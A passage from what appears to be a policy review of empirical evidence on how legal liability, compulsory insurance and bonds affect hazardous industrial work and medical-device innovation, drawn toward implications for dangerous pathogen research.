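
The records can't settle the question because they rarely show who caused a spill. Alberini and Austin had to use state totals, and a plant's number of employees is only a rough guide to its owner's wealth, since a plant with ten workers may belong to a very large company. States with many small plants also tend to have many large ones, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. In the simple regression, injuries fell as the number of large plants rose, but in the corrected one they appeared to rise with it.

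If the corrected estimate is roughly right, though, total injuries fell in the states that adopted strict liability, so leakage to small firms within those states was below 100%. The estimate doesn't show the same for leakage to other states, because a comparison between states overstates deterrence if work moves from the states that adopted strict liability to those that didn't.

### When a court shields the parent company

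The best evidence in this group comes from a court ruling that reduced liability. CERCLA makes the "operator" of a contaminated site pay, but it doesn't say when a parent company counts as the operator of its subsidiary's plant. The federal appeals courts, each of which covers several states, disagreed. In seven of the eleven, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some courts, if it had the power to. In the other four, a parent was liable only if the court pierced the corporate veil, which courts do mainly when a parent has abused the corporate form.

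In 1998 the Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent now has to pay only if a court pierces the corporate veil or the parent itself ran the polluting facility. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and monitor its performance without becoming liable. In the states covered by seven appeals courts, the ruling greatly reduced parents' risk of having to pay for a clean-up that a subsidiary couldn't afford, but it changed little in the rest of the country.

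Akey and Appel compared the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003, using the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA database in which plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They measured how emissions changed at plants in the affected states relative to plants elsewhere that had the same parent or handled the same chemicals. This rules out many other explanations, such as a parent in financial trouble cutting costs at all its plants.

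In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground at subsidiaries in the affected states rose by 5–9% relative to those at other subsidiaries. The increase was about 17% where the parent was publicly traded. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals.

Several checks suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Emissions followed similar trends in both groups of states before 1998. They did not rise at plants with no parent company, which the ruling did not affect. Releases into air and water, which CERCLA clean-ups seldom concern, did not increase either. The result also held when Akey and Appel dropped each appeals court's territory in turn, and when they compared only states on either side of a border between the two groups.

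The subsidiaries polluted more because they did less to prevent it. They became 15–17% less likely to report waste-reducing changes to their production process, such as modified equipment. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping or maintenance schedules, did not decline, and neither output nor employment changed detectably. Akey and Appel's explanation is that preventing ground pollution often requires buying expensive equipment at the start, so skipping it saves money without making each additional unit of output cheaper. In the leakage formula, the ruling changed $K$, the risk reduction from care, but had little effect on $R$, the amount of risky work.

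The increase was also largest where the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. A parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay, and the whole effect came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. The effect was stronger where the parent was itself close to financial distress or already had clean-ups under way. After the ruling, the share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from a base of roughly 4%. Investors seem to have understood what the case was worth, since shares in the parents with the most affected plants gained about 1% more than others in the days after the Supreme Court heard the arguments, though they didn't react to the decision itself.

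Akey and Appel tested whether parents had simply moved dirty work from plants in unaffected states to plants in affected ones, without polluting more in total. When they added up each parent's releases of each chemical across all its plants, the increase was about as large as before. They also added up releases across all of a parent's plants in the same industry, in case one plant had taken over another's function. That increase was smaller, at 3–4%. They attribute the smaller figure to the many unaffected plants that this method counts as affected. Shifting could also explain some of the difference, but it can't account for the main result.

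The tests cover only a parent's own plants, so they can't detect work that a parent took back from an outside contractor once keeping it in a subsidiary had become legally safer, or work that it sold to another firm. The emissions figures are self-reported and measure pounds released rather than harm. Finally, the ruling lowered liability, and an increase might not have an equal and opposite effect. The response to an increase could be larger, for instance, because a company that has already installed cleaner equipment won't necessarily remove it when its liability falls.

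The study also bears on a worry about the EcoHealth rulings, that a legal test based on control gives funders a reason to stay uninvolved. Four of the seven appeals courts had used such a test, so a parent could protect itself by keeping out of its subsidiary's daily affairs. After *Bestfoods*, those parents could supervise more closely at no legal risk. Emissions in those courts' states still rose, by about as much as in the states where the mere power to control had been enough to make a parent liable. They should have fallen if fear of liability had been the main thing keeping parents from preventing pollution. For chemical companies, at least, losing a reason to pay for prevention seems to have mattered more than gaining the freedom to supervise.

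### Layers of subsidiaries

*Bestfoods* changed the incentives of subsidiaries that mostly already existed, so it doesn't show whether companies put their most hazardous work into subsidiaries to begin with. *Sweeping it under the rug* (Lee and Bansal, 2024) examines where pollution occurs within the 67 largest US-headquartered chemical manufacturing groups. In most of these groups, the parent owns subsidiaries that own further subsidiaries, and each subsidiary is a separate company with its own limited liability.

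Lee and Bansal first took a 2013 snapshot of 7,400 workplaces, including offices, and checked which ones reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. For a typical workplace owned directly by the parent, the estimated chance of reporting was 14.4%. It rose with each layer of ownership, reaching 20.8% four layers down. The rise was much steeper in groups headquartered in states with strict environmental enforcement, from 14.3% to 33.6%. They see this as a sign that companies are shielding the parent, because the alternative explanations, such as head offices neglecting distant plants, would predict a weaker pattern in those states.

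They then followed 1,186 polluting facilities from 2010 to 2019. Each additional corporate layer between a facility and its parent company was associated with 39% higher toxicity-weighted emissions. When they measured emissions in pounds, without weighting by toxicity, and used a larger sample, the estimate implied an increase of only about 14%.

Although 39% is several times the effect that Akey and Appel found, it is weaker evidence about liability. No court or legislature changed the rules for only some of these facilities, so the number of layers above each one depended on the companies' own decisions. A group that buys a company with a dirty factory gains a layer and a polluter at the same time. A merger that adds layers above a facility may also change what the facility makes. Lee and Bansal say that they can't show causation. In their data, groups with more layers polluted more over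 the next year or two, and groups that polluted more went on to add layers, which suggests that each causes the other.

The study measures a state's strictness by its environmental spending and how often it inspects factories, which reflects regulation more than the duty to pay damages. The pattern is also less clear in the raw counts than in the estimates. Among workplaces three layers below the parent company, 12.7% were polluters, the same share as among the parents' own workplaces, and only 64 workplaces were four or more layers down. The study makes it plausible that companies use subsidiaries to shield themselves from liability, but it doesn't show how much pollution would disappear if parents had to pay for what their subsidiaries did.

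### From factories to laboratories

These studies provide good evidence that firms take less care when their owners don't have to pay, because *Bestfoods* comes close to an experiment. A corporate structure can therefore weaken liability without any factory moving or changing hands. There is much less evidence that liability drives hazardous work out to small independent firms. Entry figures and state totals are consistent with it, but none of these studies followed a dangerous process from a large firm to a small one and measured the accidents at both, and the Kepone case is only an anecdote.

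The effect of *Bestfoods* may look modest, at 5–9%, because other rules stayed in force. The federal Resource Conservation and Recovery Act still regulated how working plants handled and disposed of their waste, and solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own clean-ups. Liability might matter more in a field with fewer safety rules.

It is hard to learn much more from production data. A plant has to report to the Toxics Release Inventory only if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time employees and, for most chemicals, processes more than 25,000 pounds a year or otherwise uses more than 10,000. A start-up with only nine employees would not have to report. Most experiments also use too little material to be reported, but their danger has little to do with weight, since a few drops of a virus culture could do more harm than a tanker of solvent.

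Laboratories may also respond to liability differently from factories. A chemical plant has a product to make, and after *Bestfoods* plant owners made the same amount with less protection. A research group can often choose a different question, so liability might change which experiments people do more than how carefully they do them. Emissions data would not include the experiments that were never run. A plant manager also knows which chemicals are on the site and roughly what it would cost to contain them, whereas a researcher may discover the danger only by doing the work.

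Lee and Bansal assume that companies often can't move a polluting plant, because of what they have already invested in it and the cost of transporting materials, so they rearrange its ownership instead. A research team that needs no such plant can probably move far more cheaply. The lack of clear evidence that chemical production moved to small firms therefore gives little reason to expect research to stay where it is.

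## Studies of compulsory insurance and bonds

A firm that can't pay damages has a cost advantage over one that can, and the chemical industry's record suggests that owners use it. A legislature can try to remove this advantage by requiring every firm to show in advance that somebody will pay for the harm it causes. Texas imposed this requirement on its oil and gas producers in 2002, in a way that makes the effects unusually easy to measure.

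### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When an oil well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater or leak methane. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state may have to plug the orphan well. Since 1991 Texas had required only some operators to post a bond, a guarantor's promise to pay for the clean-up if the operator doesn't. A law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all operators. Insurers set the price of a bond based on the operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

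*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares the output of similar firms with and without the new bond in the same month, when they all faced the same oil price. This was possible for most of the rule's first year because each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them.

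Boomhower's online appendix shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers exited during the rollout year, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Small firms that remained produced about 5% less once the rule applied to them.

Most of the displaced production went to larger firms with better environmental records. In the rollout year, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of firms changed hands, compared with 9.0% in the adjacent years. These figures exclude transfers between companies with related owners, so the increase doesn't just reflect reshuffling among subsidiaries. The transfers also clustered in the month of a firm's renewal date and the two months before it, which links them closely to the rule. None of the chemical studies could trace work from one firm to another.

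Environmental damage also fell. Firms that left the industry after the rollout orphaned 65% fewer wells per lease than those that left before it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% per lease, almost entirely because small firms broke the rules less often. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled eruptions of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

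The evidence for these environmental gains is weaker than the evidence on output, because it mostly comes from comparing Texas before and after a single date. The blowout figure is the least certain, since many of the records don't reliably identify the operator. But no other Texas rule of the period seems likely to explain the improvement. The improvement was also concentrated among the small firms, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts.

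Work in Texas therefore moved from firms that could escape liability to firms that couldn't, the opposite of the relocation that critics of liability fear. Before the rule, small firms leaving the industry had orphaned about 0.089 wells per lease and large ones 0.017. If those rates applied to the leases that changed hands, $\rho$, the hazard of the work after it moved relative to before, was about 0.2.

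Some production stopped altogether, which may also have been a gain. The smallest fifth of producers each earned less than $27,000 a year, while Boomhower estimated the harm from one orphan well at roughly $120,000, a figure that depends on strong assumptions about groundwater. But a bond costs more than the expected damage, because the guarantor has to investigate each applicant and cover its own expenses, so the rule may have driven out some small firms that were worth keeping.

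The rule didn't end the problem. Texas set its bond amounts in the early 1990s, and Oil & Gas Watch reports that they fall far short of the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well. An owner with few assets beyond its bond can therefore still leave most of the bill to the state. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that across the United States low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms, and that wells which change hands are less likely to be plugged. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* that the bill for Texas's orphan wells had reached $202 million by May 2026. Rising costs and deeper wells account for part of that, so it doesn't contradict the earlier improvement. But it does suggest that companies can still use judgment-proof firms to avoid costs above the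 amount of the bond.

### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Firms in Texas that had bought no cover had to start buying it, whereas firms in Michigan were already covered and only the way they paid for it changed.

Old steel tanks under petrol stations corrode and leak. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that fines are a poor remedy because small firms can escape them through bankruptcy. In the late 1980s the US federal government began requiring owners to carry at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded by setting up state funds to pay for clean-ups. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost.

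By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995 tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. One large insurer later charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At those prices, a station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 on its premium in the first year. Replacing them a year earlier would cost roughly $2,700 in financing, so the station would save money by doing the work early.

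Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. These are the average numbers of sites reporting a leak each year, per 100 sites:

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were phasing out the worst tanks. Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculated that this extra reduction amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million in clean-up costs.

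About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that closed. Michigan's stations weren't more likely to close than those in Illinois, but the ones that did had been leakier. Drivers still needed fuel, so sales presumably moved to the surviving stations, again shifting the work to safer operators.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall as the federal rules took effect. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5. Compared with that figure, private insurance prevented about 0.94 leaks per 100 sites a year, or some 2,000 over the eight years. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, since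 inspectors check the ground whenever an owner removes a tank and the fine for concealment was $11,000 a day. They also called for others to repeat the study in the nine states that have since closed their funds. The result is good evidence that pricing by risk matters, but it comes from one state's change of policy.

### Why pollution insurers left

The state funds existed partly because private cover was scarce and expensive in the 1980s. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* (Katzman 1987) describes how the market for pollution insurance had just collapsed.

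Federal waste law required firms that treated or stored hazardous waste to prove that they could pay for accidents, including $3 million for each case of gradual pollution. By 1983 at least a dozen insurers offered such cover, and more than forty had formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984 about eight were left worldwide, most of them insuring small businesses such as petrol stations and dry cleaners. By the summer of 1986 only one would cover gradual pollution. Congress twice postponed the insurance requirement because firms couldn't buy the required cover.

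Part of the cause was financial. Insurers had set premiums low because they expected to earn high interest on the money, and then interest rates fell. Large losses on satellites and oil rigs hit the same London reinsurers (firms that insure other insurers), which then withdrew. Such a shortage tends to correct itself as premiums rise and new money comes in.

Katzman thought the legal causes were more fundamental. Superfund, and the rules that most courts applied to toxic injuries, could make one firm pay the shares of everyone who had used a dump. An insurer could inspect its own client but had no control over the dump's other users. More than forty states had also begun to count the time limit for suing from the exposure or the discovery of an injury instead of from the release of the chemical, so claims could arrive decades later. And courts were interpreting old general policies to cover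 gradual pollution that insurers believed they had excluded. The premiums collected in 1983 were only about a third of the losses that insurers eventually expected.

Tripling the premiums might not have solved this. When nobody knows the odds of a rare loss, insurers ask for much more than their best estimate of the loss, while firms tend to offer less. An insurer that can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones also has to charge them similar prices. The safest firms then drop out and rely on their own assets, which leaves the insurer with the most dangerous firms and forces the price up again.

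Insurers responded to this problem by selling policies that covered claims made during the year, even if the pollution had happened long before. An old chemical company therefore paid more because of its past operations, while a new one paid little however it behaved. Katzman warned that this could help fly-by-night firms drive out established ones. If so, compulsory insurance could encourage the relocation it was meant to prevent.

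### Are insurers good regulators?

Fuel tanks became insurable within a decade, but the heavier risks were much harder to cover. Legal scholars disagree about which case is more typical.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can often regulate risk better than governments can. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk and loses customers if it overestimates it. Once it has collected the premium, it also keeps whatever it saves by preventing an accident. A condensed version of the article from the Cato Institute gives the examples of pollution insurers sending engineers to see how a landfill is built and car insurers paying for crash tests. Insurers also developed many of the standards for preventing fires. A premium that reflects risk also leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which knows what each one would cost.

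The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that inspections and discounts mainly offset the carelessness that insurance itself causes, so they don't prove that insured firms cause less harm than uninsured ones would. They see even a deductible as only the part of the loss that the policy doesn't cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, considers that point misleading in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), because small deductibles can change behaviour a good deal. But Trout accepts that insurers sometimes cut their payouts without preventing any harm, for instance by helping clients hide damaging evidence. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further and argues that insurers as a group want risk to continue, since without it they would have nothing to sell.

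Michigan's experience is compatible with the sceptics' view. Its stations had cover both before and after the change, so the study shows that risk-based prices undid the carelessness a flat fee had encouraged, not that insured stations leaked less than uninsured ones would have. Texas is harder for the sceptics to explain, because a new duty to hold cover seems to have reduced harm there. But the firms that improved were small ones with little to lose in an accident. A wealthy company already pays for the harm it causes, and insurance could make it less careful. The evidence supports compulsory cover for firms that couldn't otherwise pay, but offers little support for imposing it on firms that could.

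To reduce risk, an insurer also needs records of past losses, or at least a sound way to estimate them, and it must be able to inspect the precautions that matter and charge less to clients who take them. The law has to be stable enough for the insurer to predict claims. The policy limit should come close to the possible harm, since an insurer that could lose only a small amount has little reason to inspect. Trout adds that insurers put more effort into large commercial clients than into small ones, and that strict liability helps because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvring. Claims that arrive decades late are hard to manage under any rule, because by then the insurer can no longer use premiums to reward or punish the behaviour that caused them.

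### Insuring research

Clinical trials meet most of these conditions. The insurer knows how many volunteers there are and what they will take, and it can afford to pay one injured volunteer's claim. Everyday laboratory injuries are similar. Insurers already adjust employers' premiums for workers' injuries according to each employer's past claims, and the Cato Institute article cites some evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

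Dangerous pathogen research meets far fewer of the conditions that make compulsory insurance workable. An insurer could check a laboratory's equipment and its list of stored organisms, but it would have few recorded escapes from which to calculate a premium, and the next experiment may differ from all earlier ones. The law is also unsettled, even after the EcoHealth rulings.

The largest difference between fuel tanks and laboratories is how much of the loss insurance could cover. The $1 million minimum for fuel tanks was eight times the average clean-up cost of $125,000, and thousands of tanks leaked independently of one another. A pandemic would be a single loss far larger than any insurer could cover. If a precaution against a $1 trillion disaster is worth $1 billion to society, it is worth only $1 million to an insurer that has sold the laboratory $1 billion of cover. That $1 million would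 still pay for some inspections, and it is more than the precaution would be worth to an uninsured laboratory with few assets.

Research can also move more easily than these industries. A Texas oil producer couldn't take its oilfield to another state, and the new rule covered every producer in Texas. A petrol station has to be near its drivers. An insurance requirement for research might exempt state-run laboratories or apply only within one country. It would then keep the work away from judgment-proof companies at home, but the work could still move to those laboratories or abroad.

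## Patent and product data on liability and innovation

Drilling for oil and storing petrol are routine work. Economists have studied whether liability also affects what people try to invent, using research budgets, patents and applications to sell new medical devices. These data are closer to research than the pollution and insurance records are. But they mostly concern product liability, where the people at risk are patients and customers, and the danger comes more from the finished product than from the work of inventing it.

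### Research budgets and liability costs

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers whose liability costs differed widely. At the average level, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by an estimated 15%, but at very high levels they reduced it. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, as one would expect if firms were worried about lawsuits over defective designs.

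The effect may reverse when damages grow large enough to make the product unprofitable. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year before damages, and a redesign costing $0.6 million a year would halve the damages. If damages are $0.5 million a year, the redesign saves less than it costs. If they are $2 million, it saves $1 million, so the firm pays for the research. If they are $20 million, damages would take all the product's earnings even after the redesign, so the firm drops both the product and the research.

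A firm's liability costs depend on what it sells as well as on the law. Drug companies do a lot of research and sell products with unknown side effects, and would do both under almost any liability rule. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents have high liability costs relative to sales, and takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty. But if firms that invent more simply attract more lawsuits, that could explain much of the positive correlation between liability costs and innovation. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate here.

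The sample also covered only large firms. If large firms with very high liability costs gave up hazardous research and small companies took it over, the data would show the decline but not the move to small companies. The rise-and-fall pattern is plausible, but the 15% is not a reliable estimate of what would happen if a legislature increased liability.

### Implant makers lose their suppliers

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) provides a stronger test, using a wave of lawsuits that few people in the industry had foreseen. Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Surgeons found that its implants were breaking up inside patients and that the surrounding bone was wasting away. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer (a plastic) for each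 implant.

When the judgment-proof firm went bankrupt, claimants instead pursued DuPont, a supplier that could pay. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. The defence costs alone were enough to change DuPont's behaviour.

Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont refused to supply makers of permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying them in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that stayed demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance or other assets to honour them. Vaccine makers have also left markets under threat of litigation, but polymer companies had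 unusually little to lose by leaving, because their sales for implants were worth only 0.005% of their sales to other industries.

Galasso and Luo use a small model to show who should be hurt. Let $p$ be the price of the material and $l$ the supplier's expected liability and legal costs per unit sold to implant makers. If those buyers purchase $1-p$ units, the supplier earns

$$(p-l)(1-p).$$

The supplier's best price is $(1+l)/2$, at which it sells $(1-l)/2$ units. As $l$ rises from 0 to 1, sales to implant makers fall from 1/2 to 0, and their research falls in proportion because they can't make the device without the material. Above 1, no price is high enough and the supplier leaves the implant market. The supplier's research hardly changes, because nearly all of its income comes from other industries. The model therefore predicts fewer new implants but about as many new polymers.

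To test this, Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They searched the text of each patent for implant-related words and counted a technology category as "implant" if at least 80% of its patents qualified. They left out jaw and breast implants, which doctors and patients might have avoided for other reasons. The remaining implants, such as heart valves and artificial hips, had not caused the litigation but used the same suppliers.

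After 1990, the average implant category produced 0.98 patents a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 it would have produced if its earlier gap with other devices had stayed the same. Part of this shortfall reflects rapid growth in patenting of other devices. The shortfall was small in 1990 and about four times as large by 1995, as more suppliers left. On the same kind of comparison, applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell high-risk implants fell by about 50%, though this estimate is less precise. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont.

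Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Hospital records showed no drop in implant operations compared with other procedures, so patients don't seem to have lost interest. Implant makers may have become more afraid of being sued, but foreign companies selling in the United States had the same reason to be afraid, and American patenting fell relative to theirs.

### Where might the implant research have gone?

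Galasso and Luo estimate that firms moving their researchers to other devices explains at most 17% of the effect. If many firms had done this, the shortfall should have been much smaller among those that worked on only one kind of device, but it was 0.46 patents a year, compared with 0.56 in the full sample.

Small firms did not take over the work either. Patenting of implants fell among small, medium and large patent holders, and it fell least among the six largest, which could afford to offer suppliers an indemnity or pay for insurance. A start-up with few assets usually has an advantage when liability rises, but in this case suppliers most wanted to avoid such customers, because Vitek's bankruptcy had exposed DuPont to liability.

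It is harder to rule out that foreign companies took over the abandoned research. They could still buy materials from non-American suppliers, some of which had few assets in the United States and so less to fear from its courts. Supply therefore survived best where suppliers were hardest to sue. American patenting also fell relative to foreign patenting, as it would if research had moved abroad. But when Galasso and Luo looked at patents that the British, French and German offices had granted to non-American applicants, they found no clear change in implant patenting relative to other devices. Foreign inventors seem to have carried on much as before, although the search could have missed some growth because the European records are incomplete and many of the French and German texts were not in English.

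On this evidence, most of the missing American research stopped rather than moved elsewhere. This was probably because inventors needed polymers from a few wealthy suppliers, even if they left a large firm for a small one. Research that doesn't depend on a few wealthy suppliers would be easier to move.

The suppliers' withdrawal also did little to separate good research from bad. Patents that later inventors often cited, a rough sign of value, declined along with the rest. A polymer company could not judge the safety of every implant made from its materials, so it refused customers as a group, much as an insurer that can't observe care charges everyone the same premium. This is an extreme case of over-deterrence, since DuPont earned five cents from a device that might be worth thousands of dollars to a patient.

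Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year for four common types, including pacemakers and artificial hips. This figure is only illustrative and does not fully count the injuries those devices would have caused, which are the reason for having liability.

### The law that protected suppliers

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, a liability shield for companies that supply raw materials and components for implants. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss the case early if it took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material was not defective. The implant's maker stays liable. In the Act's first 18 years, courts applied it in five cases, and the supplier won each time.

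Implant patenting by American firms began to recover soon after the Act passed, and within four or five years it had returned to its old level relative to other devices. It did not then rise above that level, as it would have if firms had merely postponed their inventions, so the research they did not do in the 1990s appears to have been lost. The Act's contribution to the recovery is less certain. Implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers better indemnities, and the statistical evidence for a difference before and after the Act is fairly weak.

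The Act also has drawbacks that patent counts don't measure. If another manufacturer like Vitek goes bankrupt without insurance, its patients may have nobody left to sue. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to limit their involvement, as the EcoHealth rulings do for funders. DuPont used to send some customers references to research on how the body reacted to its materials. A supplier that helped to test an implant would now risk losing its protection.

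Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever large companies sell general-purpose inputs to small, risky innovators, and name artificial intelligence and robotics as likely examples. How far a supplier withdraws should depend on how much of its income comes from these customers. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers at almost no cost. A company that earns most of its money from such customers would have more reason to keep selling to them but raise prices, demand insurance or check what they were building.

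### When patients sue the maker

Lawsuits usually target the company whose product caused the injury. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, with 215,483 cases in total, but the cases concerned only 28 of the 2,089 types of device the companies sold.

For those types of device, a company normally had a 37% chance of applying to the FDA to sell at least one new device in a given year. During litigation that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Applications from competitors selling the same type of device also fell, by about half as much, even though nobody had sued them. Applications for other types of device did not fall.

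Litigation typically lasted about seven years, and companies returned to their earlier rate of new products around the second year after it ended. The recovery came later when litigation lasted longer, so companies seem to have been waiting for the cases to finish, not just taking time to improve their designs. They had a legal reason to wait, because plaintiffs may use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Liability can therefore delay the improvements it is meant to encourage.

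Companies don't face lawsuits at random, and a failing product could discourage new launches even if no patient sued. Galasso and Luo allowed for this by controlling for recalls and reports of injuries. They also used two features of American regulation that made litigation more or less likely:

- Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of certain devices report injuries and malfunctions to a database that the public could not see. It received 5.8 million reports, and these did not make lawsuits more likely, whereas public reports did.
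- In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients could not use state liability law to challenge features the FDA had already reviewed in its most demanding approval process. Lawsuits over such devices then became less common.

Both methods confirmed that litigation reduced new products, and both gave larger estimates of the reduction than the simple comparison did. Public reports evidently help lawyers find cases, which gives companies a reason to underreport.

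Galasso and Luo's sample gives some evidence against the possibility that large companies let start-ups launch the risky devices and bought the start-ups later. The decline remained when Galasso and Luo added the applications that acquired firms had filed in the five years before the acquisition. But the sample would not include start-ups that stayed independent or sold themselves to a company outside the 45.

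Patenting did not slow during litigation and may have increased. The companies apparently kept inventing while they held back new products. Implant makers after 1990, by contrast, were short of materials for both research and production, and executives told Congress that securing supplies was taking money from new products.

Some evidence also suggests that the new devices were safer. Devices introduced during litigation had fewer reports of injury or death than earlier ones, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. The decline was larger for devices introduced after the litigation. However, the number of patients who used each device is unknown, so fewer reports could mean fewer users, and doctors might have kept the devices for healthier patients. A separate search of patent texts avoids that problem. During litigation, companies filed more patents whose titles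 or summaries mentioned safety, or faults such as errors and failures, and these made up a larger share of their patents. Words in a patent are a crude measure of safety, but the results are consistent with those from the injury reports, which have different weaknesses.

### What happens when doctors owe less

Liability can also affect research by changing what buyers want from it. A surgeon who fears a malpractice suit may want equipment that makes mistakes less likely. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied state laws that cap the damages patients can recover for pain and suffering and other nonfinancial harm. Twenty-five states introduced, repealed or otherwise changed such caps between 1985 and 2005.

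In their model, a doctor compares a new device $N$ with an old one $O$. Each has a benefit to the patient, $b$, and a risk of a bad outcome, $r$. If a bad outcome costs the doctor $H$ in expected liability, the doctor adopts the new device when

$$b_N - b_O \ge H(r_N - r_O).$$

A cap lowers $H$. Doctors then become more willing to use devices that help patients more but carry greater risk, and less willing to use devices whose main appeal is preventing lawsuits. Total demand for new devices could rise or fall.

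States had about 14% fewer medical-device patents when a cap on damages was in force, and most of the drop came after five years. The decline was largest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and slight in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change, so a general slump in those states is an unlikely explanation. A state's own caps had a much larger effect than caps in other states, partly because many of the inventors were practising doctors.

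The caps had no clear effect on the most or least cited patents, only on those in between. Liability may therefore have been encouraging useful but modest inventions, some of which doctors bought largely to protect themselves. The 14% drop in patents doesn't mean that patients became 14% less safe. Viscusi cites work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked damage caps and other limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades, not counting road deaths. That figure covers far more than medical devices and doesn't contradict the patent result, but it makes a count of inventions harder to treat as a measure of safety.

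### Safer products and safer research

Liability can make a product safer but the research behind it more dangerous. Suppose a vaccine maker expects to pay for side effects and could reduce them by experimenting on a more dangerous strain of the virus. A leak from the laboratory would then do more harm. If the maker doesn't expect to pay for leaks as well, product liability gives it a reason to run the experiment.

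None of the device studies measured how dangerous the research was. Designing a heart valve puts very few strangers at risk, so the 36% shortfall in implant patents is almost no evidence of whether liability would reduce dangerous experiments. The shortfall does show that liability can stop research on a large scale, but most of the research that stopped was on implants that were not involved in the original lawsuits.

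Patents are also a poor way to track abandoned projects. Inventors apply for a patent only after producing something to protect, so work that ends early usually leaves no record. If another company finishes the project, its patent need not mention where the idea began, and the examiner may classify it under a different technology. A shift of research to universities or public bodies would be especially hard to detect in these data, because non-profit organisations, including government bodies and hospitals, held only about 6% of the patents in the implant study.

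Patents name their inventors, so economists could follow the people who worked on implants before 1990 and see which of them later patented similar devices for a start-up, a university or a foreign company. Galasso and Luo compared groups of firms and countries but did not trace individuals. Such a study would still miss researchers who stopped patenting, and it would not show how carefully each new employer worked.

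## The history of vaccines, contraceptives and pathogen research

Patent data can show that a field shrank, but rarely why. Case histories add evidence of why companies left, such as hearings, insurance offers and company accounts, though lawsuits, regulation and profits often changed at the same time. The evidence is strongest for vaccines, because Congress changed who paid for injuries, and did so on known dates. Large companies left contraceptive research, and smaller and non-profit organisations took up part of it, but liability was only one possible cause. Dangerous pathogen research has faced so little liability that its history is mostly about other kinds of restraint.

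### The swine flu vaccine

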